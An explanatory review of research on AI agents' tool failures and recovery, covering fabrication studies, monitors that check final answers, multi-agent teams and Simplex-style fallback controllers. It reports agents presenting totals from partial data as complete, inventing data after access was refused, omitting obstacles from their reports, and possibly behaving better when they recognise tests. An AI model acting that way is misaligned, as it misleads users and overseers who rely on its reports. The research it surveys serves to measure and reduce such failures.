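Recovery multiplies the failure rate of each step by 1 − dr. In the second row, it cuts the rate from 2% to 0.56%, so an agent that never recovered would need to get 99.44% of its steps right to do as well. The last column is calculated from the chance of an undetected failure at each step, (1 − p)(1 − d). In jobs with an undetected failure, the agent may present a wrong result as finished.

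The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that every step has the same p, d and r, and that the agent never "repairs" a step that was fine. Real failures often share a cause. Suppose all 50 steps use one server that is down for 2% of jobs and otherwise works perfectly. Each step still succeeds 98% of the time, but 98% of jobs finish without any recovery. In the remaining 2%, retrying does not help. Shared causes can therefore raise the completion rate while lowering r.

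If 10 of the 50 steps are optional, the chance of completing the job without recovery also rises, from 36% to 45%.

### Detecting a failure and finding its cause

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) estimated something close to d. Six models worked on 24 tasks from the same leaderboard in 1,920 runs, most with one fault. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also complained about 26.8% of correct results. If they would have complained about the same share of wrong values even without the error, the wrong value itself led to detection in only about 44% of the remaining cases.

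Responding better at one stage of a failure did not guarantee recovery. Compared with their standard counterparts from the same families, models that reason at length before answering noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often.

Recovery was also hard to measure because even two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool clearly did harm, lowering that rate to 39.9%. After the other faults, the rate was 59% to 60%, which is within the normal variation between runs.

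Once an agent has detected an error, it needs to know what kind of error it is, because the right response to one can be useless for another. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, match common web errors to responses, including these:

| Error | Usual cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 400, bad request | The agent's call is malformed | Correct the call |
| 403, forbidden | The agent lacks permission | Stop and report it |
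| 404, not found | The address is wrong or the resource is gone | Check the address, then try another tool |
| 503, service unavailable | Overload or maintenance | Wait and retry |

When retrying, the agent should wait longer after each attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. Otherwise, many agents retrying at once can keep an overloaded server from recovering.

### Retrying, switching tools and changing the plan

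Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, compared these responses using ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built as graphs of tool calls. They designed the graphs, so they knew every valid route through each task. When the prompt warned of tool failures, nine models recovered on average from 81% of explicit errors that were temporary, but from only 38% of those that were permanent. An agent only has to retry after a temporary error, but after a permanent one it has to find a route that avoids the failed tool or recognise that there is none.

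Extra routes helped agents only to a limited extent. Agents did best on tasks where a single tool could replace the broken one. They did worse when they had to change several steps together, and worst when a task contained several such choices. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of combinations, but tasks with several of these choices also took 11 calls on average, compared with about six for tasks with simple substitutes. Agents have more chances to make an unrelated mistake in longer tasks, which may explain part of the decline.

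Some agents could recover but didn't unless prompted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when there were no faults and 49% when there were temporary, explicit errors. When the prompt warned that tools might fail and described ways to recover, it completed 75.5% despite the errors. A vaguer instruction may not be enough. Kraishan added a line asking two models to check whether each result was what they expected, and it didn't change detection or recovery.

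Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested which part of a warning helps an agent. Their program checks tool results against simple rules, such as that a price must be positive. If a result breaks a rule, the program adds a warning that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. On difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, these warnings raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Warnings without the list of tools had no measurable benefit, and more detail about the problem made no detectable difference.

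Completion stayed low even though the rules caught about 80% of such faults in a separate check, so undetected faults were probably not the main remaining obstacle. However, models also fail many ToolMaze tasks when nothing is broken.

### Larger models and harder faults

A more capable model completes more tasks, but it doesn't necessarily keep a larger share of its performance when tools break. Among the six open models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in tasks completed without faults, but only about five points in recovery. Six models from different companies are too few to establish a general rule, especially since they differ in more than size.

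*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* compares the 20-billion-weight and 120-billion-weight versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools. The researchers built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and causes faults. They classified problem reports from 1,774 public MCP projects to choose a realistic mix of faults. About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, and about 71% produced an explicit error.

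The experiment tested both models on 25 tasks with three agent frameworks, the software that passes messages between model and tools. The faults cut the average quality score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. Under faults, the larger model finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%), but its finished answers scored higher (3.68 against 3.26).

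Counting completed runs can be misleading, since more than nine in ten runs ended normally even though quality fell by 60%. The size of the loss depended on whether the model could do without the tool. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about video games, but by only 19% on unit conversions. In one run, the larger model converted every unit from memory and got nearly full marks for the result.

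The frameworks also responded differently to failures. One usually switched to another tool, while the other two more often stopped calling tools and answered with what they had. LangChain, one of those two, lost the least quality. But the framework that switched made more calls and so met about four times as many faults per run as LangChain, so the comparison doesn't show how much switching helped.

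Recovery rates were much higher in *ReliabilityBench*, by Gupta (2026), which mixed timeouts, rate limits, incomplete answers and changed data formats. Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on tasks such as booking flights. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults. A Reflexion agent, which also writes reflections on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler agents are more robust, but with so few faults, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

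Rate limits, which block an agent that makes too many calls in a short time, did the most harm because agents often gave up instead of waiting. Even so, agents completed 75 of 80 runs with only rate limits and 79 of 80 with only timeouts. These results are consistent with the low scores in the MCP study, because many of Gupta's faults cleared up on a second attempt, whereas only nine of the 1,905 faults that MCP-Injector caused were temporary or intermittent. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of faults tested.

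### Training agents to recover

Agents often learn to use tools from examples in which everything works, so they may never see a good response to an error. Vuddanti and colleagues created more than 50,000 training examples that include failures. They cut off recorded runs at the point where a tool failed and had GPT-5 write continuations in which the agent recovered. They trained four models on these examples. While an agent is running, their system also matches each new error to the most similar of about 55 stored failures and carries out that failure's stored response.

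| Model | Recovery before | With training only | With training and stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 49% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% | 61% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38% | 73% | 95% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 50% | 81% | 96% |

A recovery rate corresponds to dr in the formula, so Gemma's improvement would raise the completion rate of the 50-step job from 46% to 90%. In the tests, the improvement lengthened the average task from about 2.1 steps to 3.2, because recovery takes extra calls.

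The gains would probably be smaller with real tools. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used for training, simulated the tools in the tests, and graded the agents against guidelines that listed the expected responses. An agent could therefore score well by imitating GPT-5's idea of a good recovery, even if a real server would have responded differently. Recovery remained high on kinds of errors missing from the stored examples, but GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the agents in those tests.

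### The same error in a different place

Changing how an error is presented to a model can improve recovery without retraining the model. A model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, the model or a tool. An error normally appears only in a tool message, where the model might not act on it.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models identical errors in different forms. Some errors were temporary, so the model should repeat the call. Others pointed to a value the model should correct, and the rest were permanent, so the model should stop and tell the user. In the first experiment, five of the six models each repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary errors. When the researchers deleted the failed call and described the error in a note within the user's message, the same five models responded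 correctly to temporary and correctable errors almost every time.

Deleting the failed call made Llama 3.1 8B keep calling tools after permanent errors. It stopped in none of 60 cases, even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again". When the failed call was kept and the instruction followed in a new user message, it stopped in 59 of 60. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors in the original format, 2% with the failed call deleted, and 100% with the call kept and a new message added. For the other models, deleting the call worked about as well on average as keeping it and adding a new message, so much of the benefit of keeping the failed call is specific to Llama.

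Woo and colleagues then built the better format into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, this raised the success rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The software had to classify each error from its text, and it attached the right advice to only about 30% of errors. A version that was given the exact kind of fault raised the success rate by another 17 to 19 points. On Kraishan's tasks, the new format had no measurable effect.

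A retry can repeat an action such as a payment, so Woo and colleagues recommend advising a retry only for calls that are safe to repeat. For other calls, they recommend first checking whether the original call took effect.

### Completing part of a job honestly

If retries and other routes fail, an agent can still finish the steps that don't need the missing result and report what is missing. In the trip example, it could send the forecast and explain that it found no hotel. This is useful only if the report makes the gap obvious.

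Woo and colleagues tested this by asking a coding agent to fetch data from a service that refused it access. Without their change, the agent reported the problem in seven of 12 runs, and in five it wrote a results file with invented data. With the change, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The test covered only two models and six tasks, but it suggests that agents capable of reporting a failure sometimes hide it because of how they receive the error.

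### Teams with a faulty member

A designer can have several agents work together so that one catches another's mistakes. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested this by deliberately making team members faulty. Accuracy fell by 23.7 points in a linear team, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5 points in a flat team, where agents discuss the work as equals, and by only 5.5 points in a hierarchical team, where a higher-level agent oversees the others.

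The researchers attribute the hierarchical team's advantage to the higher-level agent, which can compare several answers to the same subtask. In a linear team, the next agent may see only a wrong answer. The higher-level agent is still a single point of failure.

Some of the faulty agents were also easier to correct than a real faulty agent might be. The researchers had instructed them to make mistakes, but the agents gradually stopped following that instruction and accepted their teammates' corrections. An agent that is wrong because its model has learned something false or its data is corrupted might defend its answer.

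### Why a second agent can miss the same mistake

Comparing answers helps only if the agents make different mistakes. Separately trained models often fail together, as separately written programs do in N-version programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time.

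Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when they were wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 picked the same wrong answer out of nine.

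A simple model shows why such blind spots limit a second agent's usefulness. Suppose a share s of the first agent's mistakes come from blind spots that the second agent shares, so it misses all of these. If it catches a share c of the rest, the detection rate is:

d = (1 − s)c

With c = 0.9, d is 0.9 if the agents share no blind spots and 0.45 if half of the mistakes come from shared blind spots. In the second case, adding a third agent that has the same blind spots but otherwise checks the work independently raises d only to 0.495, and adding more such checkers cannot raise it above 0.5. In the 50-step job with r = 0.8, the third agent raises completion from 53% to 54%, compared with 76% to 81% if there are no shared blind spots.

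Agents can also make the same mistake because they use the same data. If two agents read a price from the same corrupted database, they will probably agree on it even if their models are completely different. Checking a second database, or running an agent's code in a test, can therefore catch mistakes that another agent would miss.

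## When a system continues on wrong data without noticing

Retries and alternative tools are of no use to an agent that doesn't notice that its data is wrong.

Systems that can produce a sensible answer from incomplete input are especially prone to this problem. That ability often helps them degrade gracefully, as when a network recognises a dog in a picture with one corner missing. But a guess can look exactly like an answer based on complete data. The damaged word network of Hinton and colleagues, for example, gave the exact meaning of a different word.

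Suppose a program reads handwritten forms, and when a digit is illegible, it guesses and is right 90% of the time. It gets more digits right than a program that leaves illegible digits blank, but its user can't tell which guesses are wrong. If the digits were left blank, the user would know which ones to check.

### A total from half of the rows

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe an agent that had to add up the revenue in a table. Its tool returned only half of the rows and no error. The agent added these up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", about a third less than the correct total of $48,750.

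The agent added the rows it had correctly, but its claim that the total was "across all rows" was false. The missing rows didn't stop the calculation, since any set of rows has a sum, and 32,000 looks as plausible as 48,750. A conventional script that added up whatever it received would have printed the same number, so this mistake isn't unique to learned systems. To notice it, the agent would have needed something to check the result against, such as a count of the rows in the table.

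Kaynar and colleagues call this a fabrication, their term for any final answer that states wrong or unsupported values as fact. The term covers correct sums of incomplete data as well as numbers an agent made up.

### How often agents fabricate

The case comes from an experiment with real files, databases and a local web server, so when an agent tried to open a locked file, the operating system returned a real error. The researchers wrote 30 tasks, each with a known answer and another way to reach it if the usual one failed. They used nine types of fault and ran four agents three times on each suitable combination of task and fault, which made 2,100 runs with a fault.

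Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the correct one. It counted a run as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. The last column below is the share of definite answers that were wrong, calculated from the other figures:

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Wrong among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
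| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. About half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek-V4's. Most of this difference would be missed by comparing only their success rates.

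Some fabrications may not have been caused by a fault. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered a fault, and weak models get some answers wrong even when all their tools work.

The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Wrong among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 49% |
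| Garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 23% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 20% |
| Locked file | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 70% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 28% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 10% |

Of these faults, a locked file left agents with by far the fewest correct answers. But agents usually reported that they had failed, so the user knew to get the data some other way. Partial data led to more correct answers but also far more false ones. When an agent gave a definite answer after meeting a locked file, it was wrong 70% of the time, so such answers deserve particular suspicion.

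The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates how often partial data leads to fabrication. The fault occurred in 307 of 324 runs, but in 84 of these it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row, so only 223 runs had damaged data. If all the fabrications came from those runs, the rate among them would be about 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault influences fabrication more than the model does, though the difference is modest. Fault type explained about 6% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the model explained about 4%.

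### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues propose that agents fabricate through a mechanism they call silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees it, then builds its answer on that data without retrying or mentioning a problem. This differs from fabrication under pressure, which would come after many failed retries had filled the agent's context with errors and used up its steps.

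They first looked at retries after persistent faults. Contrary to the pressure explanation, fabrication was less common when agents retried more. When agents retried a visibly failing call at most once, 20.7% of runs ended in fabrication. When they retried three or more times, 7.0% did, and 82.2% ended in honest failure.

However, this comparison exaggerates the link between retrying and honesty. A call that returns partial data does not visibly fail, so runs with partial data almost always fall in the group with few retries, and these runs have the highest fabrication rate. When agents were denied access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often they retried.

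The researchers therefore also counted how often the agent repeated a call that had returned partial or garbled data. In 554 of 609 runs with such a call (91%), the agent repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. This is consistent with silent ingestion, but an agent that noticed the problem and went straight to another tool would also have a low count.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence. At the same point in the same tasks, the tool returned either misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable:

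| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents admitted failure about equally often in all three cases. A refusal mainly led them to give correct answers instead of fabricated ones. They could often find the right data by another route, but partial data gave them no reason to look for one.

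The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 37% and 33%, so most of its fabrications must have had some other cause.

### Errors without an error message

Kraishan's agents noticed explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. A separate model judged whether the agent had treated a tool result as a problem. It was shown that result and the agent's next message, but was not told whether a fault had occurred.

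Agents noticed 91% to 92% of each type of explicit error: timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. These errors require quite different responses, so the similar rates suggest that agents were reacting mainly to the error message. Timing doesn't explain why agents noticed wrong values less often, because timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same step.

Kraishan created wrong values by changing a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list, or replacing a field. Some of these changes may be impossible to detect, so even a perfect agent might score below 100%. If a bank balance is 30% too high and the agent has no other record of the account, it can't tell that the balance is wrong. But it can detect a fuel reading above the tank's capacity by comparing the two numbers.

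The study's measure of recovery misses much of the harm that wrong values can do. It covers only the final state of the simulated files, accounts and bookings, which wrong values barely affected. If an agent reads a wrong balance and passes it on to the user, the account doesn't change, so the run can still count as recovered even though the user got a false answer.

In the ToolMaze benchmark, silent faults include impossible values such as a negative number of items in stock. Zhu and colleagues found that agents recovered from about 28% of temporary silent faults and 18% of permanent ones, compared with 81% and 38% for explicit errors.

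*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) isolates the effect of a single fault by recording an agent's run with working tools, then running the agent again with all but one of the tool results unchanged. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios. On average, the agents handled 92% of the scenarios in which a tool failed openly, but only about 48% of those in which data was outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or missing and the tool reported no error.

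In one scenario, the user asks for India's latest population figure. The tool returns 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census, instead of a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. The result includes the year, so an agent can recognise that the figure is out of date. Three of the five agents still presented it as current, while the other two gave the 2024 figure.

Mazumder and Lia also tested automatic retries on their weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B. Retries raised its score on timeouts from three out of ten to ten out of ten, but its score on outdated data fell from four to three. In the recovery formula, retries raise the chance of repairing a detected failure but not the chance of detecting one.

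The samples are small. The same agent without any fixes passed eight of ten server-error scenarios in one evaluation and five in another, so a difference of one or two scenarios means little. Mazumder and Lia also wrote the defective-data scenarios themselves and treat their findings as a hypothesis. Still, agents handled silent faults much worse than explicit ones in all three studies, even though the studies used different tasks and measures.

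### Whether reasoning helps

When Kaynar and colleagues made their four agents act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. With partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%. The share of correct answers stayed at about 46%, so the additional fabrications replaced admissions of failure. Writing out their reasoning apparently made the agents more likely to admit that they didn't have the right data, but didn't help them find it.

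Kraishan's results seem to point the other way, since reasoning models noticed problems less often than their standard counterparts. The gap was 16.6 percentage points for the Qwen models, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, but only the Qwen gap was clear under every analysis.

Both results can be true because the experiments compared different things. One removed written reasoning entirely, so it measured the effect of having some reasoning rather than none. In the other, the standard models could still comment on a result before acting, so it measured the effect of longer reasoning. A brief remark that a list looks incomplete might provide most of the benefit.

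The studies also measured different outcomes. Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers, whereas Kraishan checked whether the agent's next message showed that it had detected the problem. In Kraishan's study, a model that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. This could lower the scores of reasoning models in particular, since they may work through a problem before they write the message.

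Kraishan suggests that long reasoning helps a model think of another action more than it helps the model check a value. Reasoning models did change their next action more often, which fits this explanation, but three pairs of models are too few to confirm it. Neither experiment found that reasoning increased recovery.

### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch fabrications. It uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reviews the agent's steps once an error has appeared and can send advice. Before the agent submits an answer, the monitor makes up to four checks:

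1. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, a program recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved.
2. The program looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if none of them appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result.
4. The monitor's model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

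When a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise its answer. This makes false alarms less harmful, because an agent with a correct answer can submit it again.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, correct answers were at 54.7% and fabrication was at 13.4%. An early version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. A program can compare numbers reliably, but a model that only reads an answer often cannot verify it.

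The two Llama agents gained most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% for the smaller and from 33% to 55% for the larger. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points, perhaps partly because the program sometimes miscalculated the expected value and rejected a correct result. Some of the overall gain may come from the stronger model's advice rather than the checks, since the monitor called that model an average of 6.4 times per run.

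The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the fourth check, the fabrication rate was 40.7%, no better than with no monitor. In 224 of the 324 runs, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared. Recalculating the revenue total would not have revealed the missing data either, because 32,000 is the sum of the rows the agent received.

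To detect missing rows, a program needs information from outside the damaged result. A database tool could return the number of matching rows along with the rows, and a program could report an error if the count didn't match the rows returned. For outdated or contradictory data, Mazumder and Lia suggest checking dates and comparing the results of different calls. Programs that look for silent data corruption in training also compare a suspect result with a repeated calculation or with other workers' results.

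Such checks produce an explicit error where the system would otherwise miss the fault. The experiment with three kinds of tool result suggests that this would help a lot, since agents fabricated less than half as often after a refusal as after partial data. But someone has to foresee each kind of defect, and a rule that prices must be positive does not catch a price that is 30% too high.

### What instructions can and cannot do

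An instruction takes far fewer resources than a monitor, but it may help only with problems the agent has already noticed. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value they had not obtained from a tool. Overall fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. For locked files, it fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data it was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies.

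Telling a model to look for problems doesn't necessarily solve this. In Kraishan's tests, models noticed 59.6% of wrong values when told to check each result and 60.6% without that instruction. In earlier work by Sun and colleagues, a short warning helped models detect silent errors, but those models only had to judge a single result. An agent in the middle of a task also has a plan to carry out, which may make a general instruction less effective.

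The more detailed warning in ToolMaze helped some models. With temporary silent faults, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task completion rate from 7% to 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%. Both remained far below their scores without faults, and MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve.

The amount of detail in the instructions differed, and so did the faults. An agent that checks for impossible values can find a negative stock count, but that check won't reveal a wrong number that looks normal.

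### Obstacles left out of reports

An agent can also notice a problem and not report it. The coding agent that Woo and colleagues tested sometimes wrote a file of invented data after a service refused it access. A less obvious case is an accurate report that leaves out an obstacle. For example, an agent might write that it has corrected a program without mentioning that it couldn't run the tests because a file was missing.

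OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the company's two new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers these omissions in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

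OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This is consistent with the effect of the honesty instruction on locked files. In both cases, the agent had already encountered the obstacle and only had to mention it.

Tests may not show how often a model fails to report obstacles in ordinary use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, it will omit more of them in real work than the tests suggest.

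The log of an agent's tool calls records a missing file even if the agent doesn't mention it, so users don't have to rely entirely on the agent's own account. A program can compare the errors in the log with the final report and flag any the report omits. This works only for failures that produce an error, since the log entry for a partial read looks like a success.

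## Falling back to a simpler method with known limits

When a learned system detects a problem, it can hand the task to a simpler method that engineers understand well. The simpler method may perform worse, but engineers can work out in advance how badly it can do, which limits how far performance can fall.

### The Simplex design

Control engineers often build such a fallback with the Simplex architecture. According to Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, a capable controller that nobody has fully verified, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks for danger and can switch to a verified safety controller.

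The safety controller can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. This doesn't complete the flight, but according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safety controller only has to maintain or restore safety. The monitor determines whether the learned controller's proposed actions reach the machine.

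### When to switch

The monitor has to switch to the safety controller while the machine is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on. A machine can enter an unrecoverable state before it suffers any harm.

Suppose a delivery robot drives towards a wall at 4 metres per second, and its safety controller brakes at 2 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is:

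stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking)

The robot therefore needs 16/4 = 4 metres to stop. If the monitor switches to the safety controller when the wall is 3 metres away, the robot hits the wall at 2 m/s, even though the controller works perfectly.

Switching at exactly 4 metres is also too late if the monitor checks only every half second. If the learned controller can accelerate at 2 m/s², the robot could be 2.25 metres closer by the next check and moving at 5 m/s. It would then need another 6.25 metres to stop. To guarantee that the robot stops in time, the monitor has to switch whenever the wall is less than 8.5 metres away.

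That margin can prevent the system from using much of what the learned controller can do. At 5 metres, the learned controller might already be braking to stop beside the wall, but the monitor would take over anyway. In a crowded warehouse, the safety controller might be in control most of the time.

A better monitor checks the proposed command instead of assuming the worst one. If the learned controller proposes braking at 1 m/s², the robot will be about 1.9 metres closer at the next check and moving at 3.5 m/s. It will then need another 3.1 metres to stop, so the monitor can accept this command at 5 metres.

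Another way to avoid unnecessary switches is to let the two controllers share information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safety controller sends limited information to the learned one. Synergistic Simplex extends this sharing to perception, the software that interprets sensor data.

### What the guarantee depends on

The robot's guarantee holds only if the brakes work as expected. Suppose a wet floor halves their effect. If the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge at 8.5 metres and the robot accelerates until the next check, it will hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s. Allowing for wet floors would raise the switching distance to 14.75 metres, and the robot would have to switch at that distance on dry floors too, unless it could tell wet floors from dry ones. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction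 from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general. Quick switching rules are only as reliable as the mathematical description of the safe region behind them, and a restrictive description makes them overcautious.

The monitor also needs correct sensor readings. If the distance sensor is stuck at 20 metres, the monitor never switches.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers can use a backup controller without verifying it in advance, by having a monitor check its plans while the machine is running. Before the monitor accepts a command, the backup controller must produce a plan that would keep the machine safe afterwards. If the plan passes the check, the monitor stores it and accepts the command. Otherwise, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one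 case study, neural networks prevented collisions among F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. But a small onboard computer may not finish these checks before the next command is due.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the monitor and the safety controller to run correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the learned controller, one crash can stop all three.

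### Using a prediction without depending on it

A Simplex monitor has to notice danger in time. Other methods limit the harm from a wrong prediction without detecting that it is wrong. Computer scientists call these methods algorithms with predictions, and they judge them by dividing the algorithm's cost by the lowest cost possible for someone who knew the future:

- **Consistency** is the highest this ratio can be when the prediction is right.
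- **Robustness** is the highest it can be for any prediction, however wrong.
- The loss is **smooth** if the guaranteed ratio rises gradually as the prediction error grows.

The standard example is ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 per day, buying them costs 10, and the skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. A skier who did know would buy at once if the season lasted at least 10 days and rent otherwise.

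Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent for nine days and buy on day 10. In the worst case, the skier pays 19 when 10 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.9. Buying on any other day gives a higher worst-case ratio. For example, a skier who buys on day 5 of a five-day season pays 14 instead of 5. As the purchase price rises, the best possible ratio approaches 2.

Trusting a prediction completely is riskier. A skier who expects a long season and buys skis on day 1 pays ten times what renting would have cost if the season lasts only one day. If the skier expects a short season and never buys, the total rent can reach any multiple of the lowest possible cost as the season goes on.

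Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar published a compromise in 2018. It has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust in the prediction. With a purchase price of B, the skier buys on day λB if the prediction is for at least B days, and on day B/λ otherwise. With B = 10 and λ = 0.5, that means day 5 or day 20:

| Season length | Best cost | Long season predicted (buy on day 5) | Short season predicted (buy on day 20) | No prediction (buy on day 10) |
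|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 days | 5 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 days | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 days | 10 | 14 | 10 | 19 |
| 20 days | 10 | 14 | 29 | 19 |

The general bounds come from the worst cases. If the skier correctly expects a long season, they pay less than λB in rent and B for the skis, for a total of less than (1 + λ)B. The lowest possible cost is B, so the ratio is below 1 + λ = 1.5. If the skier correctly expects a short season, renting throughout is the best choice and the ratio is 1.

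If the skier wrongly expects a long season, the worst case is that it ends the day they buy. They have then paid up to (1 + λ)B when renting would have cost λB, a ratio of at most 1 + 1/λ, which is 3 when λ = 1/2. If the skier wrongly expects a short season, the worst case is that it lasts at least until day B/λ. They then pay up to B/λ in rent plus B for the skis, when buying at the start would have cost only B, so the ratio is again at most 3. With a price of 10 and λ = 1/2, the exact worst-case ratio is 1.4 when the forecast is right and 2.9 when it is wrong.

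Trusting the prediction more improves the first bound but worsens the second. With λ = 0.1, the bounds are 1.1 and 11. With λ = 1, the skier buys on day 10 regardless of the prediction, and both bounds are 2.

The guarantee is also smooth. If the prediction is wrong by η days, the ratio is at most

1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) × best cost)

and never more than 1 + 1/λ. For example, if the prediction is 10 days and the season lasts 8, the bound is 1.5 + 2/(0.5 × 8) = 2, and the actual ratio is 14/8 = 1.75. The cost itself can still jump, however. In a nine-day season, a correct prediction leads to a cost of 9, while a prediction of 10 days leads to a cost of 14. The bound hides this jump because it allows a ratio of 1.5 even when the error is zero.

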